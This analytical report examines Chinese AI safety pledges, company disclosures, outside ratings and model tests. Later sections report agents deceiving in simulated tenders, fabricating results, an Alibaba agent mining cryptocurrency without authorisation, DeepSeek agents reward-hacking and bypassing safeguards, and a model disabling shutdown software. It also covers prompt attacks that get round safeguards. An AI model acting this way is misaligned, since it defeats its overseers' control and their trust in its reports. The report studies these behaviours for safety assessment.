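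The AIIA asks for more than the Seoul commitments do on data, infrastructure and open source. The data and infrastructure commitments mostly protect companies and their customers from attackers. They also matter for frontier safety because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards, but they can't prevent this once a company publishes the model. The open-source commitment is potentially more important for Chinese companies, which publish many of their best models, but its brief mention of appropriate measures gives them little basis for deciding whether to publish one.

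### Singer's explanation

Singer believes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The two make similar promises in similar, sometimes identical, language, and the AIIA version came seven months later. A Chinese origin helps to make an idea legitimate at home, and he sees a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, shortly before moving towards the international one. In October 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

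He also reports that the organisers of the Seoul pledge approached Chinese companies before the summit. This makes it less likely that the others stayed away because they were not invited. A domestic pledge lets a company make comparable promises without appearing to accept rules from London or Seoul.

Singer offers an economic explanation for the missing thresholds. The Chinese government wants AI to stimulate growth, and its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years did lasting damage. Promises to halt development could look like another round of heavy regulation, so red lines were unattractive at the time.

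This explanation is plausible, but CAICT did raise the subject with signatories. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked them for details of their work, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are safety frameworks of the kind the Seoul commitments require. CAICT seems to have been willing to recommend such frameworks but not to make them a condition of signing.

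CAICT's January 2026 report similarly distinguishes "red lines" from criteria for acceptable frontier risks, and advises developers to set both. Its example of red lines is Alibaba's compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, and its example of risk criteria is OpenAI. CAICT also summarises the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, omitting the thresholds and the promise to halt.

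### The disclosures of July 2025

The commitments were voluntary, but CAICT followed up quickly. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a website that CAICT and the AIIA had set up.

The disclosures cover all six commitments. CAICT's summary mentions safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. These are the right subjects to disclose, and a risk baseline could show whether a company had anything like the risk thresholds that the Seoul commitments call for.

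Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found the entries brief and "relatively generic", with little insight into what individual companies did. There were only 43 disclosed practices, about 2.4 per company, although CAICT may have merged similar answers. If each of the 18 companies had disclosed one practice for each commitment, there would have been 108.

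CAICT's report also gives examples of company practices, without saying whether they come from the disclosures. They are at least a guide to the work that CAICT considers good:

- China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks in its infrastructure, its services and their use.
- iFlytek examines the code of its training platform and the interfaces through which customers use its models, and tries to break into them.
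- Tencent's Zhuque lab has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.
- Ant Group has put a "safety fence" around its assistant Zhixiaobao, which analyses users' intentions, emotions and topics to keep answers under control.
- Researchers from Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University and a Singapore university on a way to find violent, discriminatory or sensitive terms in training data.

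Four of the five examples concern general risk guidance, cybersecurity or the content of answers. The last covers both ethics and content control, because the same filter screens for discriminatory and politically sensitive material. None concerns weapons or loss of control. For tests of deception and hidden dangerous abilities, CAICT cites Anthropic, OpenAI and several Western research groups, but no Chinese company. Some signatories may run such tests privately, but if so, CAICT either did not know about them or chose not to cite them.

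The disclosures are the companies' own claims, and CAICT's account describes no systematic check of them. CAICT presents testing as a future step that would help ensure that the companies' statements are true and their measures work.

### The expanded text of 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai conference, CAICT and several partners released a new version called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The framework keeps the substance of the first five commitments and adds a seventh, to international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills.

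The sixth commitment changed most. It now commits companies to studying the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and preventing its misuse in high-risk situations, but defines neither term. At the same event, Yu Xiaohui warned that advanced AI could help people to misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so CAICT probably had such misuse in mind. Concordia AI judged that the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety.

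The revision also had a drawback: it removed the clause that had joined ethics and frontier safety, seven months after that clause was introduced. The text now mentions misuse, but it no longer mentions bias, discrimination, uncontrollable elements, agents or robots.

MIIT's ethics measures of March 2026 did the opposite. They include fairness as a review criterion, but their drafters cut the duty to assess misuse. Since CAICT works for MIIT, the two changes may reflect a division of labour, with misuse under *anquan* and fairness under ethics. But different people may also have edited the two texts for unrelated reasons.

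#### DeepSeek's absence

DeepSeek signed the 2024 commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, reports that the company was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The article treats compliance as the real test of Chinese developers' concern for safety, but a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek had withdrawn its support.

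The published framework does not support that conclusion. It names members of CnAISDA as sponsors but does not list company signatories, so Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu are absent too. CAICT announced that it would work with the companies that had already signed to put the framework into practice, so the new version may have been a plan for the next stage rather than a new pledge for companies to sign.

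DeepSeek may have skipped an event or declined a private request, and the authors may know of a list that CAICT did not include in its announcement. On the public evidence, DeepSeek's absence means very little. A detailed account of how it tests its models before publishing the weights would be a better sign of its attitude.

Because the list is missing, it is unclear whether the companies that signed the original text have accepted the new duty to prevent misuse. In January 2026, CAICT still counted 22 signatories of the original commitments and described the disclosures under the original six headings.

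### Agents and the pledges of 2026

The AIIA addressed agents again in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions these commitments as part of the alliance's earlier work on agent safety, which also includes industry standards.

The subject soon became urgent as OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer and online accounts, spread rapidly in China. On 5 February, a vulnerability database under MIIT warned of security risks in some versions. In March, the national computer emergency response centre warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The AIIA focused on the cloud companies through which many people run such agents, collecting examples of good practice from them and conducting security tests.

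This is a sensible place to intervene because a few cloud companies can protect many users. It also shows how the alliance approaches loss of control in practice. When an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, its owner has lost control of it, but the remedies are familiar from cybersecurity. An agent that pursues a harmful aim of its own would need different tests.

Other bodies have since added their own pledges. In July 2026, the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies among the first signatories. The same month, MIIT helped guide an action plan on international AI ethics governance that calls for action by governments rather than companies, according to Xinhua's *China releases action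 plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

A company such as Tencent has made one pledge on AI safety in general and another on agents' use of personal data, and it also has legal duties to review ethics. All three cover privacy. The same staff could prepare the paperwork for each, but the company would answer to different organisations.

### State backing as a strength and a limit

Neither the AIIA commitments nor the Seoul commitments include penalties. But a Chinese company has stronger practical reasons to respond to CAICT than to the organisers of a foreign summit, because CAICT helps write the industry's standards, tests models and advises MIIT, the ministry that oversees AI companies. Singer argues that MIIT's support gives the pledge particular weight for this reason.

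Some evidence supports his view. Eighteen companies responded within months of CAICT's request, whereas Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI appear never to have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. The comparison is slightly generous to the AIIA, because a short description of a safety team is much easier to write than a framework with thresholds. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which covers organisation, procedures and risk control. The first commitment is largely about the same subjects, so a voluntary promise may again become a more formal requirement.

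The same closeness makes the AIIA a poor judge of its members. CAICT drafted the commitments, collects the disclosures and would probably help to check them. It works for a ministry that wants the companies to grow. At least six of the first 17 signatories have also been vice-chairs of the alliance: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, 360 and the state-owned China Mobile. An organisation in this position can press a company in private, but it has little reason to announce that a leading Chinese developer has broken its commitments. CAICT has usually published the results of its model tests without naming the companies.

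The alliance would find it even harder to object to something the state wants. A more independent body could have asked Megvii and SenseTime what the police do with their software. It could also have insisted on a promise to halt, even while the government was encouraging companies to build faster. If Singer is right about why that promise is missing, the companies were not the only obstacle to including it.

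State backing could also favour stricter rules. If Beijing decided that developers should set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, the AIIA could ask nearly all the important developers at once. Since the alliance already asks for risk baselines, CAICT could start by asking each signatory to publish the baseline for its most capable model and say what it would do if the model exceeded that baseline.

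## What outside ratings and tests show about the companies

Most public information about how Chinese companies handle AI ethics and safety comes from the companies themselves, including the short accounts that AIIA signatories disclosed in July 2025. Outsiders can check it by grading what a company publishes or by testing its models. Graders put the Chinese developers in the lower half of the industry. Testers find serious weaknesses in Chinese models, but American models share some of them.

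### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI developers, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its researchers gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven experts gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in six domains. Each expert graded only domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

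The table shows the Chinese companies' grades beside those of Anthropic, which came first, and Meta, which ranked just above Zhipu.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | B |
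| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.66) |

Since the winter 2025 edition, Zhipu has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. Zhipu's lead over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

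Nationality does not explain the ranking by itself. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and Mistral finished below DeepSeek.

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from safety benchmarks. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta in that category. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected and credited it with disclosing how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers found little to assess. This category covers tests for dangerous capabilities, checks by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

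The reviewers also credited Alibaba with a two-layered approach to safety, involving the Qwen team and the company's security team, neither of which is the ethics committee. This partly explains who looks after Qwen's safety, which Alibaba's descriptions of its committees leave unclear.

#### Missing answers and Chinese documents

Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so not answering directly lowers a company's rating a little. It may lower the rating more indirectly, because a company that doesn't reply is judged on public evidence alone, and the survey asks about subjects that companies seldom write about in public, such as whistleblower protection and the internal use of new models. Zhipu replied but still got the same grade as Alibaba for information sharing and a lower one for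 governance.

The institute applied the same search protocols to every company. Its methodology chapter describes no procedure for finding or translating Chinese-language documents, so it is hard to know how many relevant ones its researchers missed. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in China as head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. All seven received a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions, but these summaries could not show how well the companies followed them.

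The index also leaves out Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot, because the institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026. Its evidence predates Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3, and the institute cannot verify what companies claim about themselves.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI avoids some of these problems by testing models directly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, introduced in late 2025, calculates a risk index for each model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index does not cover discrimination or illegal content.

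*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports early results showing that, over one year, the highest risk index recorded so far rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. The risk index for cyberattacks rose early for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models and then fell.

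The first set of figures shows the highest value so far, so it cannot fall even when later models are safer. The trends for each family of models are better evidence about the companies, and they suggest that some Chinese developers have reduced a risk after letting it grow. A higher index also does not prove that a developer became careless, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same safeguards.

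Later results are less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia reported in AI Safety in China that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of the increase, but the models had also become much more capable.

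### CAICT's tests

CAICT tests models for both content and frontier risks. Ding had concluded that its published results narrowed to hallucination alone in early 2025, but he corrected this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, explaining that he had missed a detailed July 2025 assessment of coding models.

#### Fifteen coding models

CAICT assessed 15 open-source models that write or explain code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

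AI Safety in China gives the main findings:

- When testers described what they wanted in ordinary language, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In 9.5 percent of outputs, the code could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks, which use specially worded requests to get round a model's safeguards.
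- When testers asked for existing code to be rewritten for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

These are poor results for models that anyone could download, and they come from CAICT, which has no obvious reason to embarrass Chinese developers. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers generally cannot tell whose models did badly. But only four models rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk.

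The results are also old. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and other Chinese institutions found that none of seven frontier models could get past real cyber defences such as web application firewalls. Less than a year later, GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's simulated attacks.

CAICT published the coding results in November 2025 in a report that also covers political and other sensitive content. For example, CAICT and Ant Group had examined DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Six percent of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. A company that filters only the final answers would miss this material.

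CAICT observed in the same report that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with China's laws, policies and values. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this would cause very severe harm but was unlikely in the near future.

#### AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released a much broader version of its benchmark. The original, from 2024, tested content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. According to Concordia AI, the new version adds three areas:

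- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and the platforms on which they run

On paper, CAICT now has one test suite that covers both ordinary content risks and the most severe ones. A company could use it to run a single testing programme in which the same engineers prepare a model for both.

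It is less clear that companies will do this. They register voluntarily, and ChinAI's examples from the first 2026 round are separate tests, including ones for coding models, smartphones and development platforms. A company could presumably get a certificate in one category and avoid the others. The categories announced for the first half of 2026 also cover only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT has given no clear date for testing and publishing the rest.

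CAICT's first test results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Such an agent might decline to write an insult but follow an instruction to delete someone's files. A good content score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will refuse harmful tasks.

A shared test suite can save work and make results easier to compare, but each danger still needs its own tests. Writing them also takes different kinds of expertise, since an expert on illegal content may not know how to detect a model that hides its abilities.

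### Deception and resistance to shutdown

Researchers outside the companies have begun to test for some of the behaviour that CAICT added to its benchmark. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents powered by Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Cybernews' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that the review found no evidence of an agent escaping to the wider internet by itself or evading shutdown. Most cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures.

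In one experiment, agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests* reports that false claims appeared in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 percent with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. American models behaved similarly. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the three Chinese models' deception reportedly increased by 12 to 20 percentage points. That must be a different measure, because rates of 84 and 88 percent cannot rise by 20 points.

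In another study, researchers tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files. Some agents invented results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they had failed, although they had information showing this. This matters to a business that relies on an agent's reports, even if the agent has no larger aim.

An incident at Alibaba happened outside a deliberate test of this kind. Researchers developing an agent called ROME found that it had connected to an outside machine without being told to and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected the activity and stopped it. The AI Safety Index reviewers may have been referring to this incident when they wrote that Alibaba had properly addressed an agent's unauthorised behaviour.

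Reuters asked Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu for comment, and none replied. Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny than American ones, and fewer warnings from their own employees. The small number of known incidents in China is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose

According to The AZB, DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had engaged in reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. Agents in its production training system had tried to get answers through unintended channels, and some had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls.

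DeepSeek deserves credit for revealing this, since outsiders could hardly have discovered what happened inside its training system. Tightening access is a sensible remedy, but it only blocks a particular route, and an agent may still look for another. It is also unclear how often the agents tried this or whether DeepSeek changed the training that rewarded it.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, later tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The group used DeepSeek's public service and received no money, free computing power or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations in October 2026 and found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several of them, including blackmail scenarios.

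In 39 percent of tests, the DeepSeek model responded to a warning of imminent shutdown by disabling the software meant to shut it down. The figure fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly required the model to allow shutdown. Developers can easily add this instruction, but those who don't know about it get the less safe behaviour. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

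Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Its behaviour in ordinary use could therefore be better or worse than in the tests.

Moonshot has tried to make a model less dangerous before releasing it. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments while keeping the model's general coding skills.

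On Moonshot's internal cyber test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and it is unclear whether a 9.5-point drop would make much difference to a competent attacker.

The method suits open weights better than the filters Zhipu built for GLM-5.3. A user who downloads Kimi cannot recover skills the model never learned by switching off a filter, although someone with enough data and computing power could train it to hack. The model is also less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find and fix flaws.

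Moonshot also said it does not want the weights it publishes to push hacking ability beyond the "absolute frontier", according to The Indian Express. Zhipu gave no comparable limit when it delayed GLM-5.3. But Moonshot's limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. If the "absolute frontier" includes American models that only vetted customers can use, Moonshot could stay within the limit and still publish the most dangerous hacking model that criminals can download.

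Moonshot had not signed the AIIA's safety commitments by July 2025, so its example suggests that a company can take a costly precaution without joining its rivals' pledge.

### Reports from the wider technology industry

The companies in these ratings and tests are a small part of the industry. *A Jarring Global AI Governance Deficit* (2026), by the large Chinese asset manager ChinaAMC, covers a broader group, the 50 companies in the STAR 50 index of Shanghai's stock market for technology companies. ChinaAMC worked with the proxy adviser ZD Proxy to search the companies' ESG reports for 2025 for particular terms.

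| Subject | Companies that mentioned it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Data security, privacy or cybersecurity | 49 |
| Science ethics in general | 48 |
| AI | 46 |
| AI ethics, responsible AI or AI risks | 11 |

Nearly every company's report mentioned science ethics, but fewer than a quarter mentioned ethics or risk in connection with AI. General ethics language seems to have become routine in these reports, perhaps because reporting rules encourage it. Its presence does not show that a company reviews its AI projects.

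Counting terms is a crude method because a firm can mention "responsible AI" once and do nothing, or have a working ethics committee and describe it in other words. ChinaAMC also put ethics and risk into one category, so its count cannot show how many firms treat them separately. The leading AI developers are mostly private or listed elsewhere. A chipmaker may also have less need for a chatbot policy than Tencent does.

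ChinaAMC also has an interest in the subject, because it sells investment products and is building its own framework for evaluating "responsible AI". That framework becomes more useful if investors believe companies are neglecting the problem. This doesn't make the count wrong, and the firm says a UNESCO study found similar gaps worldwide.

### Poor safety or unfamiliar disclosure?

Some evidence supports taking the low grades at face value. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai AI conference, concludes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. It also finds that regulators remain focused on information security and content. Several people Asia Society spoke to blamed American limits on computing power, which they said left laboratories with less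 for testing. They may be right, but this explanation also helps anyone who wants the limits lifted.

The companies' defenders can argue that graders reward Western forms of disclosure, and the AI Safety Index gives this argument some support. Five of its ten indicators for information sharing concern a G7 reporting scheme, an EU code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a statement against developing superintelligence until it is safe, and the institute's own survey. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. The list has no indicator for filing a model with the CAC, registering an ethics committee or signing the AIIA's commitments. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy.

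The Future of Life Institute partly accepts this argument. It told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because the government already imposes requirements on them, with fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5 percent of turnover. A chatbot filed with Chinese regulators has also been through content tests that the law does not require of American companies.

This defence works fairly well for ordinary harms but badly for frontier safety. In its summary of Chinese law, the institute finds no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so even a perfect filing would contain little that could raise an F for risk assessment. The reviewers also took regulation into account. The institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to the rules they operate under, so their grades might have been even lower without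 those rules.

China's rules do not require regular red-teaming for frontier risks, according to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whom ChinAI quotes. She says the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Companies may be giving the government frontier test results that the public never sees, but they would have nothing to report about dangerous abilities they never looked for.

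Direct tests are a fairer comparison because their results do not depend on where a company files its paperwork. The tests of misuse support the critics. The coding models CAICT tested often helped with attacks, and testers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The evidence that Chinese models lag on deception is much weaker, since American models made similarly deceptive statements in the simulated tender.

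Regulators are starting to ask companies for more. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for anticipating frontier risks. The group's priorities for the year include agents and safety guardrails, but not tests of whether models help with weapons. In September, the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses agents' autonomous actions and access to resources. DeepSeek's account of reward hacking also came out in September, too late for the summer index, so the next edition will show whether such disclosures improve a Chinese company's grade.
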